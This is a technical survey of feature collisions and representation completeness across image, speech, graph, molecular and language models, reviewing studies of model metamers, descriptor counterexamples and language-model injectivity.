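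Many networks shrink an image by keeping only some of the values in a layer, which can cause unwanted collisions. If a layer keeps every second number, the striped signal (1,0,1,0) and the flat signal (1,1,1,1) both become (1,1). This effect is called aliasing, and the usual remedy is to smooth the signal before shrinking it. If the layer first averages each pair of neighbours, the striped signal becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the flat one still becomes (1,1). Smoothing has collisions of its own, since (0,1,0,1) also becomes (0.5, 0.5), but they involve finer differences.

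In the 2019 experiments, reducing aliasing made the speech networks' matches more recognisable, except at the deepest layers. In the 2023 study, a version of AlexNet with smoothing also had much more recognisable matches at the intermediate layers, but they improved little at the last ones. Aliasing can therefore explain only part of the discrepancy.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

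An adversarial example shows that a network lacks an invariance that people have, whereas a collision shows that it has one that people lack.

Adversarial training targets the missing invariances directly. For each training image x with label y, it looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

minimise the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

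where ε limits the size of the change. This objective never compares a photograph with noise, so it was not obvious that it would make collisions look any better.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50s trained with and without adversarial training by matching features at the layer just before the class scores. They started from one photograph and searched for an image whose features matched those of another. With an ordinary network, the search often ended at an image that still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target whichever image the search started from. It also did so when the search started from noise, and when the target came from a class that the network had never seen in training.

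A further experiment suggests why. The team limited how far the search could move from its starting image. A small change to the image was enough to bring the ordinary network's features close to the target's, but the robust network's features got close only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training.

A toy example shows how this affects what a match looks like. Suppose the feature is x₁ + 100x₂, where x₁ stands for something clearly visible and x₂ for a faint pattern, and the search has to raise the feature by 10. Gradient descent changes x₂ by about 0.1 and x₁ by only 0.001, so the image looks almost the same as before. Adversarial training penalises the large weight because it lets a tiny change in x₂ cause a large change in the feature. If the feature becomes x₁ alone, the search has to change x₁ by the full 10, which people can see.

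Engstrom and colleagues call the robust features "approximately invertible", which describes the images their searches ended on. A search finds only a few of the images that share a target's features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at that layer and 150,528 input values, so those images typically form a family of at least 148,480 dimensions, however the network was trained.

The 2019 team judged the resemblance by eye. Feather and colleagues later measured it by testing how often people recognised the matches. They used five adversarially trained image networks with different designs and perturbation limits. People recognised each network's matches significantly more often than those of its ordinarily trained counterpart. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Matches generated from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs.

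The scores also make the improvement look larger than it is, because viewers had to choose one of 16 answers. If people recognise half the images and guess on the rest, they get 53 per cent right. Partial information raises the score further, since someone who can tell only that a picture shows an animal can guess among the five animal categories and be right 20 per cent of the time.

Each speech network begins with a fixed model of the inner ear, which turns the sound wave into a cochleagram, a map of frequencies over time. The team could therefore apply adversarial changes to either the sound wave or the cochleagram. Changes to the sound wave improved recognition in four of five comparisons with ordinary networks, while changes to the cochleagram improved it in every comparison and by a larger amount.

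Robustness to adversarial examples doesn't itself seem to make the matches recognisable. Across 26 image networks, it had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the last layer's matches were, but most of that came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. People also recognised matches from the version of AlexNet with smoothing much more often than those from a version that began with a model of the brain's first visual area, although the two were about equally robust.

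These results can be reconciled with Jacobsen's 2019 finding that training for robustness can make invariance-based examples more common. Jacobsen's examples lie close to a real image, while the searches for matches start from noise, far from any photograph. Such training could improve a network's behavior far from real images while making it worse near them.

### Showing one network's matches to the others

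A match that people fail to recognise might reflect something that all these networks ignore, or something peculiar to the network that produced it. Suppose the target is (4,7,2) and three networks compute the following features:

| Network | Features | Target (4,7,2) | Match (4,7,9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second numbers | (4,7) | (4,7) |
| B | Second and third numbers | (7,2) | (7,9) |
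| C | Sum and difference of the first two | (11,−3) | (11,−3) |

A search on network A can end at (4,7,9) because A ignores the third number. Network B's features change when the third number changes, so B does not share this invariance. Network C shares it, although its features differ from A's.

Real networks are harder to compare because their features have different meanings and sizes, so Feather and colleagues compared class labels. They gave each network's matches to the other networks and recorded how often those networks chose the target's class. If a second network gives the match and the target different labels, its features for the two must also differ. Matching labels are weaker evidence that the features match, because inputs with different features can get the same label.

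Matches from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to 28 other image networks, and matches from self-supervised networks did no better. The other networks recognised matches from adversarially trained networks significantly more often, which suggests that this training removes some of the invariances specific to each network. Smoothing to reduce aliasing had a similar effect at the intermediate layers.

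People and networks also tended to recognise the same matches. The team compared the average human score with the average score of the other networks for 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks. The correlation was 0.86 for one set and 0.94 for the other. If the networks had mostly shared invariances that people lack, they would have recognised one another's matches while people could not, and the correlation would have been low.

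The result also gives testers a cheap substitute for human judges. Before paying people to look at a new network's matches, testers can run the matches through a collection of existing networks.

Another common way to compare networks with people misses most of these differences. Researchers often score an image network by how well its features predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. The first five networks in the study ranked between 1st and 59th on a score of this kind, and the late matches of all five were unrecognisable. For the highest of the four visual areas tested, the correlation between the brain score and human recognition was 0.45, which was not statistically significant. Noise in the data would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.92.

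### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable matches come from invariances specific to one network, an input that matches the original in several networks should be easier to recognise. In the small example, only (4,7,2) matches in both A and B, but (4,7,9) still matches in both A and C because they ignore the third number.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with real networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search takes ten steps towards matching one network's features, then ten towards matching the next network's, and keeps cycling through a set of three or four networks. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth.

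Matches from early layers were recognisable for every set. At 80 per cent depth, single networks still gave unrecognisable images, but a set of four ordinary convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) gave recognisable ones. Robust convolutional networks did too, though this is less surprising because their matches are easier to recognise even from a single network.

Vision transformers behaved differently. Four ordinary transformers, matched together, gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while four robust ones gave natural-looking images that still scored low on recognisability. So adding networks is not enough on its own. The four transformers may share invariances that the convolutional networks lack, as A and C do in the example.

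In 2023, every ordinary network tested had unrecognisable matches at late layers, which could have meant that those layers do not contain enough information to recover a recognisable image. The late layers of the four convolutional networks, taken together, evidently do contain enough. But each network still has its own unrecognisable matches, so this result does not help an application that uses only one.

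The recognisability scores should also be treated with some caution, because they come from networks. Lukas and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that networks and people recognise the same matches, but that finding concerned matches made for one network at a time. An image optimised for four convolutional networks may be easy for a fifth to classify even if a person cannot. Lukas and colleagues also used nine measures of image quality, but some of these depend on network features too.

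### Moving as far as possible from the target

An ordinary feature-matching search does not try to make its result look different from the target. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that does aim for a difference. Stretch-and-Squeeze, as they call it, pursues two goals at once:

- make the image as different as possible from a reference image at one stage of the network;
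- keep the activation of a single unit at a later stage as close as possible to its value for the reference.

The reference is usually the image that most strongly activates the chosen unit, such as the output unit for "cup". The two goals compete, so the method keeps the images that no other candidate beats on both.

The method also works without gradients. A separate network, trained on natural images, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm tries many such lists, keeps the more successful ones and varies them. A tester therefore only needs to measure activations, so the method can be used on real neurons, where nobody can compute a gradient.

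When the method maximised the difference in the pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it maximised the difference at a middle layer, it mostly changed texture, and at a late layer it mostly changed pose.

The team then asked 25 people, and several other networks, to sort the images into 12 classes. Overall, images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one, as in the 2023 study. But this advantage shrank when the team used the method to look for differences at deeper layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier.

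This qualifies the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it, because the two studies use depth differently. Feather and colleagues varied the layer at which the features had to match. Tausani and colleagues always matched the same output unit and varied the layer at which the images had to differ. Their result suggests that adversarial training mainly removes inhuman invariances to pixel changes, which it trains against, and is less effective at removing invariances to changes in more abstract features.

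Stretch-and-Squeeze is a weak test of completeness. It matches only one unit's activation, so collisions are certain to exist, and the match is rough. Across 77 output units of the robust network, the unit's activation was on average 34 per cent lower than for the reference. The picture generator also keeps the search among fairly natural images, so the method would probably miss the noise-like matches that ordinary searches produce.

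### Letting people steer the search

All these methods search for inputs that a network treats as the same, then test whether people do too. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) instead start by searching for images that people cannot tell apart. Since they cannot run gradient descent on a person, they use a network to generate changes to an image and a viewer's answers to decide how far to take them.

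The search starts from a photograph and changes it in directions derived from an early, a middle and a late layer of a robust ResNet-50. At each layer, the team computes how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions. These numbers describe the picture's texture but not where anything is in it. For each layer, the team then uses a statistical method to find three main ways the numbers vary across 1,000 photographs. Each can be increased or decreased, which gives 18 directions in all.

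In each trial, the viewer says which of two images matches a third. The system makes the next change larger or smaller depending on the answers, and generates new images within seconds. The search converges on the point in each direction where people begin to notice the difference.

Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to changes based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches people's less well than its late processing does. This seems to be the opposite of the 2023 result, in which the discrepancy grew with depth.

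The two studies measure different errors, however. MAME finds changes that affect the network's representation but that people don't notice, whereas the earlier searches found changes that people notice but the representation doesn't reflect. A late layer can have only the second problem, while an early layer can easily have only the first, because it keeps almost everything, including detail too fine for people to see.

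The comparison between layers also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The team scaled each direction by how much natural photographs vary along it. This is reasonable, but changes of equal size on this scale may alter the pixels much more at one layer than at another. MAME also uses the stricter rule that equivalent images must look the same, and viewers may see a difference between two images even if they would call each one a dog.

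### Whether an unrecognisable match is a failure

The class test shows that a network ignores something people use. Whether this is a fault depends on what the network is for. A classifier trained on photographs has no obvious need to handle static correctly, since nobody will use it to label static. Feather and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that many functions can fit the same training data, and that two systems can agree on natural inputs while disagreeing about everything else. But they reply that sensible changes to training and design brought networks closer to people, so the disagreement is not inevitable.

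That reply is convincing if the network is meant as a model of human perception, which was their main interest. It does not show that an ordinary classifier is bad at classifying. But some practical uses require a network to preserve what people perceive. For example, an engineer might clean up a noisy recording by changing it until its features match those of clear speech. This is the same search that produces the matches, so it could end at a sound that has the features of clear speech but that nobody can understand.

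The brain may also not have the kind of representation that the test assumes. Someone who recognises a word regardless of the speaker might still represent both the word and the speaker, in separate directions, and read off the one they need. In the simplest version, the representation is the pair (word, speaker), which is injective even though its first entry is the same for every speaker. Feather and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that training networks on several tasks might help, because a network that also has to identify the speaker cannot discard the voice.

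Perhaps each person has peculiar invariances too. If we could search one person's brain for matches, other people might find them unrecognisable, and the networks would be no stranger than we are. We have no method for running that search yet. The team's main argument against this explanation is again that several changes to the networks greatly reduced their peculiar invariances, so a system can recognise objects without so many. People could therefore lack them, but this result doesn't establish whether they do.

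The results might also reflect the search more than the network. Starting from different noise or using a different optimisation method changed how the matches looked, but people still could not recognise them. Adding a smoothness prior helped less than adversarial training did.

The choice of search matters more when comparing networks. A network may have both recognisable and unrecognisable inputs that match a target, and the search may not sample them evenly. If people recognise 60 per cent of one network's matches and 40 per cent of another's, the difference could come partly from which matches the searches tend to find. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect such a bias but say they cannot rule it out.

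A network can also easily get a perfect score without recognising anything, by copying its input. Researchers therefore have to combine the test with a measure of what the network can do.

Relying on human judges adds work, since every new network needs new viewers or listeners. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of search to graphs, where a mathematical definition of equivalence can replace the judges.

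## Graphs and molecules: exact equivalence and rare collisions

Two graphs are equivalent if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. Two molecules are equivalent if shifting and rotating one as a whole, and swapping its identical atoms, turns it into the other. Reflections usually count too, because mirror images have the same energy. A computer can check these rules exactly for small inputs. For example, in *On representing chemical environments*, Bartók, Kondor and Csányi (2012) compare two clusters through the dot products between their atoms' positions. They try every reordering of the atoms and keep the smallest difference, which is zero exactly when the clusters are equivalent.

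### Matching a graph network's activations

A graph neural network computes features for every node, starting from input numbers that describe the node, called attributes here. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours and applies learned weights. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* attacks six such networks on five datasets, where the task is to label each node.

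In the main experiment, the edges stay fixed and the search changes only the attributes. It starts from random values with the target's mean and spread, then reduces the difference between the two inputs' first-layer activations. Four of the datasets have discrete attributes, such as zeros and ones, which can't change in small steps, so the search assigns each attribute a continuous number and adjusts that instead. To run the network, it replaces the largest of these numbers with 1 and the rest with 0, but it calculates the gradient from the continuous numbers.

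Each cell below gives the cosine similarity between the optimised and target attributes (100% means they are proportional), followed by the share of nodes that kept their predicted label.

| Network | Cora | PubMed | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4%, 96.4% | 22.2%, 99.9% | 5.0%, 84.3% |
| GIN | 10.4%, 97.1% | 19.3%, 99.8% | 2.3%, 90.9% |
| GAT | 15.0%, 95.0% | 41.9%, 99.9% | 32.4%, 81.7% |
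| Graphormer | 14.8%, 94.6% | 42.7%, 99.8% | 46.3%, 82.8% |

These are near-collisions at best. The paper gives a figure for the activation match in only one case, GAT on PubMed, where it was 98.71 per cent.

The paper blames the causes described earlier for image classifiers: there are directions in which small changes barely affect the activations, and ReLUs add more of them. To test this explanation, the team replaced the ReLUs, widened the layers, trained the networks adversarially and added connections that carry a layer's input past it. All four changes improved a "consistency score":

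score = s · m + (1 − s) · (1 − m)

Here s is the similarity of the attributes and m is the share of matching labels. The score is hard to interpret because it rises when fewer labels match if s is below one half, as it is in all the main results. GCN scores 14.1 per cent on Cora and 19.2 per cent on Squirrel, even though its Squirrel results look less like their targets. A change that only made the activations harder to match could therefore look like an improvement.

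The team also retrained each network on the optimised PubMed attributes and tested it on the original data. Accuracy was 71 to 78 per cent, compared with 76 to 78 per cent after ordinary training, so the optimised attributes evidently keep most of the information needed to predict the labels. The paper describes GAT's results as "completely impairing" another network, GraphSAGE, but GraphSAGE's accuracy fell only from 76.7 to 74.7 per cent.

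A second experiment changed the edges of the graph for two of the networks. The resulting graphs had almost the same structure as their targets, but only about 80 per cent of the labels matched. The paper concludes that metamers of this kind do not exist for these networks. A failed search cannot establish that, and such collisions are possible. For example, six nodes with identical attributes can be connected in one ring of six or in two rings of three. Every node has two identical neighbours in both graphs, so a GCN gives every node the same features at every layer. Varied attributes may prevent this in real datasets, but the experiment does not prove this.

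### Two environments with the same triangles

Many models predict a molecule's total energy by adding up a contribution from each atom. Each contribution depends on a descriptor, a list of numbers that describes the atom's surroundings. The descriptor is a representation in the sense used so far, although it is often computed from a fixed formula rather than learned.

A simple descriptor lists the distances from the central atom to its neighbours. A more detailed one lists triangles, recording each pair of neighbours' distances from the centre and the angle between them. SOAP, a popular descriptor introduced by Bartók and colleagues, contains this information as a power spectrum. The corresponding bispectrum describes the tetrahedra formed by the centre and three neighbours.

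Researchers widely believed that the triangles were enough to identify an environment, and numerical tests by Bartók and colleagues seemed to support this. Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, showed that it is false. Their simplest counterexample has four identical atoms on a circle around the central atom:

| | Directions of the four atoms | Angles between pairs |
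|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0°, 45°, 135°, 180° | 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135°, 180° |
| Second environment | 0°, 45°, 90°, 225° | 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135°, 180° |

In the second environment, the two 45° angles share the atom at 45°, but in the first they share no atom. No rotation, reflection or exchange can change this, so the environments are not equivalent.

SOAP cannot distinguish the pair, and neither can any other descriptor that depends only on the list of triangles. Pozdnyakov and colleagues name four others: the Behler–Parrinello symmetry functions, FCHL, MBTR and the smooth version of DeepMD. The bispectrum distinguishes this pair but has collisions of its own. The simplest one Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that does not involve mirror images has seven neighbours.

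The atoms do not have to lie in a plane. Suppose three neighbours are at (c, 0, d), (e, f, g) and (−e, −f, g), and a fourth is at either (0, a, b) or (0, −a, b). The fourth atom's dot product with the first is bd in both cases. Its dot products with the second and third are bg + af and bg − af, which swap when a changes sign. Because the second and third atoms are equally far from the centre, the list of triangles doesn't record which value belongs to which atom.

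This family has seven free parameters, while describing four neighbours up to rotation takes nine. The colliding environments therefore form a set of codimension 2, two dimensions fewer than the whole space. This set has measure zero, so the triangle descriptor is generically complete for four neighbours.

### The cost of being near a collision

Suppose the atom at 45° in the first environment moves to 46°. The angles are now 45°, 46°, 89°, 134°, 135° and 180°, each within one degree of its counterpart in the second environment, though the lists are no longer equal. The two arrangements are still very different and may have very different energies. A model could learn both energies only by changing its prediction sharply over a tiny change in the descriptor, which makes it harder to train and less reliable nearby.

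Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured this effect on distorted methane molecules on and around the colliding family. With a descriptor centred only on the carbon, the typical error in the predicted energy was 12 kcal/mol for SOAP and 0.011 kcal/mol for the bispectrum. The SOAP errors were large even for molecules that were not exact collisions. Adding SOAP descriptors centred on the hydrogens reduced the SOAP error to 0.027 kcal/mol, because at least one hydrogen has different distances to its neighbours in the two colliding structures.

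They then generated about 3 million random methane structures. None collided exactly, but some came close. As the training set grew, models based on triangles improved more and more slowly, even when they used descriptors centred on every atom. The bispectrum reduced the error by 40 per cent, to about 0.5 kcal/mol, with the full training set, though the simpler descriptor could do better when there was little training data.

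The codimension helps explain why random structures came so close. The share of random inputs within a small distance ε of an exceptional set is roughly proportional to ε raised to the codimension. Ignoring constants, the closest of 3 million random inputs would be about 1/1,700 of a typical distance from a set of codimension 2, and about one sixth of a typical distance from a set of codimension 8.

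A feature-collision attack on randomly chosen targets could easily miss rare collisions. A target outside the exceptional set has no exact collision, so with a strict enough tolerance the attack would find none, however many starting points it used. Testers therefore need to include targets from known difficult families and record near-collisions at several tolerances.

Nigam, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations*, run the molecular form of the attack, moving randomly placed atoms instead of changing pixels. When the descriptor is incomplete, different starting positions can lead to different environments that match the target descriptor equally well. They found new pairs of environments with nearly identical descriptors, including for descriptors built from groups of three and four neighbours. Parsaeifard and Goedecker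 (2021), in *Manifolds of quasi-constant SOAP and ACSF fingerprints*, started from a known structure and repeatedly moved the atoms in directions that barely affect the descriptor. They found whole families of structures whose descriptors nearly match.

The importance of near-collisions in ordinary chemistry is less clear. The bispectrum also gives a model more information about every structure, so its better accuracy does not show that near-collisions caused all of SOAP's errors. In *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors*, Domina and Ceriotti (2026) write that the practical implications are "not conclusively established" and note that the most direct evidence comes from very large datasets of very high-energy structures. Ceriotti also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

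### Passing distances between atoms

A graph network can treat atoms as nodes and label each edge with the distance between its ends. Passing messages lets it combine distances in ways that a single list cannot. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, give a pair of five-atom structures that shows how this works. Both contain A = (1,1,0), B = (−1,−1,0), C = (2,0,2) and D = (−2,0,−2). The fifth atom, E, is at (0,1,1) in one and (0,1,−1) in the other. After one round of messages, each atom has the following list of squared distances to the others:

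| Atom | First structure | Second structure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 8, 14 | 2, 6, 8, 14 |
| B | 6, 6, 8, 14 | 6, 6, 8, 14 |
| C | 6, 6, 14, 32 | 6, 14, 14, 32 |
| D | 6, 14, 14, 32 | 6, 6, 14, 32 |
| E | 2, 6, 6, 14 | 2, 6, 6, 14 |

C and D have swapped lists, but the five lists together are the same, so the structures still collide. In the second round, each atom also receives its neighbours' lists. The atom with the list 6, 6, 14, 32 is at a squared distance of 6 from A in the first structure and 14 in the second, so this round separates the two structures.

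Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti also built pairs of structures that no number of message-passing rounds can separate, even if every atom exchanges messages with every other. These collisions are rarer than those of the triangle descriptor. The basic family has codimension 8, and *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs* (2023) shows that the distance-based test behind these networks separates almost every set of points.

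Some of the colliding structures are nevertheless realistic enough to matter. The team found three pairs among clusters of four water molecules:

| Pair | Energy of one structure | Energy of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 eV | 2.43 eV |
| 2 | 0.39 eV | 2.07 eV |
| 3 | −0.65 eV | 0.04 eV |

A distance-based network must predict the same energy for both members of a pair, so its error is smallest when it predicts their average. Even then, the typical error over the three pairs is about 1.1 eV, compared with a typical thermal energy of 0.025 eV at room temperature. SchNet, a distance-based network from 2017, improved steadily on ordinary water clusters but could not get below this limit on the colliding ones. A model using SOAP did get below it, because SOAP includes angles.

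### Networks with a proof of completeness

Describing larger groups of neighbours removes particular collisions, but no fixed level of detail removes them all. Domina and Ceriotti describe a ring of 9 atoms and a ring of 10 on the same axis. A descriptor that covers groups of up to eight neighbours and records angular detail up to order 10 gives the same values however far one ring turns relative to the other. Detecting the turn requires resolving a pattern that repeats 90 times around the axis, and this descriptor can resolve at most 8 × 10 = 80 repeats. Turning one ring by 2° therefore produces a collision, because the new structure differs from the original but has the same descriptor values.

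Domina and Ceriotti also found pairs of structures that agree on every group of up to seven neighbours, no matter how much angular detail is included. Language models helped them find these pairs, partly by identifying a related pair that music theorists had already published as patterns of notes. Domina and Ceriotti acknowledge that their most extreme structures are very far from plausible chemistry.

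A distance-based network can become complete if it processes the structure once for each atom, with that atom marked. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (2024) proves this for a design called GeoNGNN. The mark gives the network a fixed reference point, but the network must store features for every pair of atoms rather than for each atom.

Other networks, such as MACE and Tensor Field Networks, keep features that rotate with the molecule. Earlier work proved that these networks are complete if the features have a high enough order, a measure of their angular detail, but did not give the required order. Hordan, Derksen and colleagues (2026) give the first explicit bound in *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds*. It grows with the square of the number of atoms and comes from a result about the degree polynomials need to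 separate all non-equivalent structures. For ten atoms, the required degree is at least 24 and at most 1,626. They also construct structures that MACE cannot separate if the order is too low.

Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds* that a much simpler design is enough. For each atom, the network computes two vectors, each a sum of the other atoms' positions with learned weights. If the vectors do not lie on one line, they and their cross product form a set of axes that rotates with the molecule, and the network records every atom's position along these axes. Symmetry can force the two vectors onto one line, but the proof uses a 1957 classification of balanced arrangements on a sphere to show that the network can still distinguish such structures.

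Under the theorem, almost every choice of weights separates any given pair of non-equivalent structures. A single choice that separates all pairs may need many copies of the network side by side. The paper shows that 81 copies are enough for ten atoms with one extra number each.

The experiments used one copy and 21 pairs that distance-based networks cannot separate. With random weights, the new network separated every pair in all 100 trials, while a distance-based network separated none. But with layers 4 units wide, the outputs for one pair differed by 7.7 × 10⁻¹². Training at that width succeeded in 129 of 210 runs, and in all 210 at a width of 32. Dym and colleagues conclude that wider layers are needed in practice, although the theorem holds at any width.

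To limit such near-collisions, *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) aims for a stronger property than completeness, called bi-Lipschitz, which requires positive constants c and C such that

c · d(x, y) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ C · d(x, y)

for all inputs x and y, where d(x, y) is again the distance between x and the nearest equivalent copy of y. If c is 0.1, for example, two inputs at a distance of 1 must have features at least 0.1 apart.

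## Language models: searching for two prompts with the same hidden state

Two prompts are equivalent under the strictest definition only if they are identical, which is also the easiest definition to check for text. A representation is then complete exactly when it is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different hidden states.

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, each layer updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, a step called attention. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. Only the last position's hidden states can depend on the whole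 prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that position's state at the last layer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never have the same last-position state, even though several steps in a transformer lose information when taken alone. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's average from each entry and rescales the result to a standard length. In its basic form, it gives (1,2,3) and (10,20,30) the same output.

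### Why almost no choice of weights gives a collision

The proof fixes two prompts and varies the weights. For example, suppose a tiny model has one number for each token, e_a and e_b, and a multiplier for each position, p₁ and p₂. Its state for a two-token prompt is the sum of each token's number times its position's multiplier:

state(ab) − state(ba) = (p₁e_a + p₂e_b) − (p₁e_b + p₂e_a) = (p₁ − p₂)(e_a − e_b)

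The prompts collide only if p₁ = p₂ or e_a = e_b. Each condition holds only on a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional weight space, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy either one with probability zero.

In a real transformer, the difference between two prompts' hidden states is too complicated to factorise, but it is still a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they switch off everything except the embeddings and position vectors. If the prompts differ earlier, they make the last position attend almost entirely to the first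 position where the prompts differ.

There are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, and so finitely many pairs. A finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so random initial weights almost surely give the two prompts in each pair different hidden states, for all pairs at once.

Training could undo this. If the loss in the tiny model is ½(p₁ − p₂)² and the step size is ½, one step of gradient descent replaces both multipliers with their average, so ab and ba collide whatever the initial weights were. The proof has to show that the usual loss for language models does not have this effect. It uses the determinant of the Jacobian of the training step, which is zero wherever the step flattens a small region of weights. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it is non-zero for at least one choice of weights, so it is non-zero almost everywhere. Therefore, no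 finite number of steps can move a set of weights with positive volume onto the exceptional set.

This theorem covers every prompt for almost all choices of weights, unlike Kakarala's theorem, which covers almost all signals under one fixed map.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a real-analytic activation function. ReLU is not real-analytic, because max(w, 0) is zero for every negative w but not for positive w. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found that all of them use smooth activation functions that are real-analytic. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density. The theorem covers gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, including when it uses small batches of data.

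von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. Clipping the gradients and storing weight updates at low precision both fall outside the theorem, although they are common in practice. There is also a more basic gap. A computer can store only finitely many different weights, and any finite set has measure zero, so a statement about almost all real-valued weights does not strictly cover any stored model.

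The proof separates prompts of different lengths using position vectors added to the embeddings, as in GPT-2. Llama and many other newer models instead encode position by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights. In such a model, the prompts "a" and "aa" would collide for every choice of weights, because attention takes a weighted average and the average of identical vectors does not depend on how many there are. The special start token that usually precedes a prompt prevents this collision by adding a different vector to the average. Von Strauss's version of the theorem accounts for such collisions by assuming that at least one choice of weights separates all the prompts.

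### Searching among real prompts

To test trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code. They compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. No two states were within 0.000001 of each other, the team's threshold for a collision. The smallest distances for four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
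|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Llama's last-layer minimum as 1.274.) Some of the closest pairs for Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that differed only in the number of newlines at the end.

The distances grow with depth, which the team interprets as deeper layers separating prompts more sharply. But the vectors also get longer. When von Strauss corrected for length in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. That study also found no collisions among its 100,000 texts at any layer.

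In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Gemma-3-1B, and again finding no collision. That number fits Gemma if they compared only continuations of the same prompt, since its vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give only about 12.6 billion pairs across all ten prompts.

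If this reading is right, the two prompts in each pair differ only in their last token. The last position can probably preserve that difference most easily, because its state starts out as that token's embedding, while information about earlier tokens has to reach it through attention. The second search is therefore exhaustive only for a narrow class of pairs that are fairly easy to keep distinct.

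### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models and found no collisions. The smallest last-layer distances were:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

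They write that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance, but this is not true of Llama or Mistral at 4 bits. The larger distances also don't necessarily mean better separation, since quantisation may have made the vectors longer. The team also found no collisions in two larger 4-bit models, with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, but its states can still take a vast number of values. Rounding the states themselves threatens injectivity more directly. Von Strauss found no collisions among the sampled prompts with 8-bit states and a modest number with 4-bit states, mostly in deeper layers.

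von Strauss also proves a simple condition under which rounding is safe. If the smallest distance between the states of a set of prompts is m, and each state has d numbers, then rounding every number to a multiple of a step smaller than m/√d cannot merge any two of them. With Llama's last-layer minimum of 0.620 and its 4,096 numbers per state, the step must be below about 0.0097. At the first layer, where the minimum is 0.001, it must be below about 0.000016. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so coarser rounding may also be harmless.

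### How close counts as the same

A distance of 0.000001 is a very strict threshold for a collision between vectors with thousands of entries. For comparison, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports how far the states of TinyLlama-1.1B move when the same prompt runs in two different 16-bit number formats. The average shift over 50 prompts was 0.0021 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last.

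Both shifts are larger than the smallest distances between different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which were 0.001 and 0.620. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and because a change of format might move two similar prompts in the same direction and keep them apart. Still, it suggests that some pairs the search counted as distinct are about as close as two runs of a single prompt, and so could be near-collisions when measured against rounding noise.

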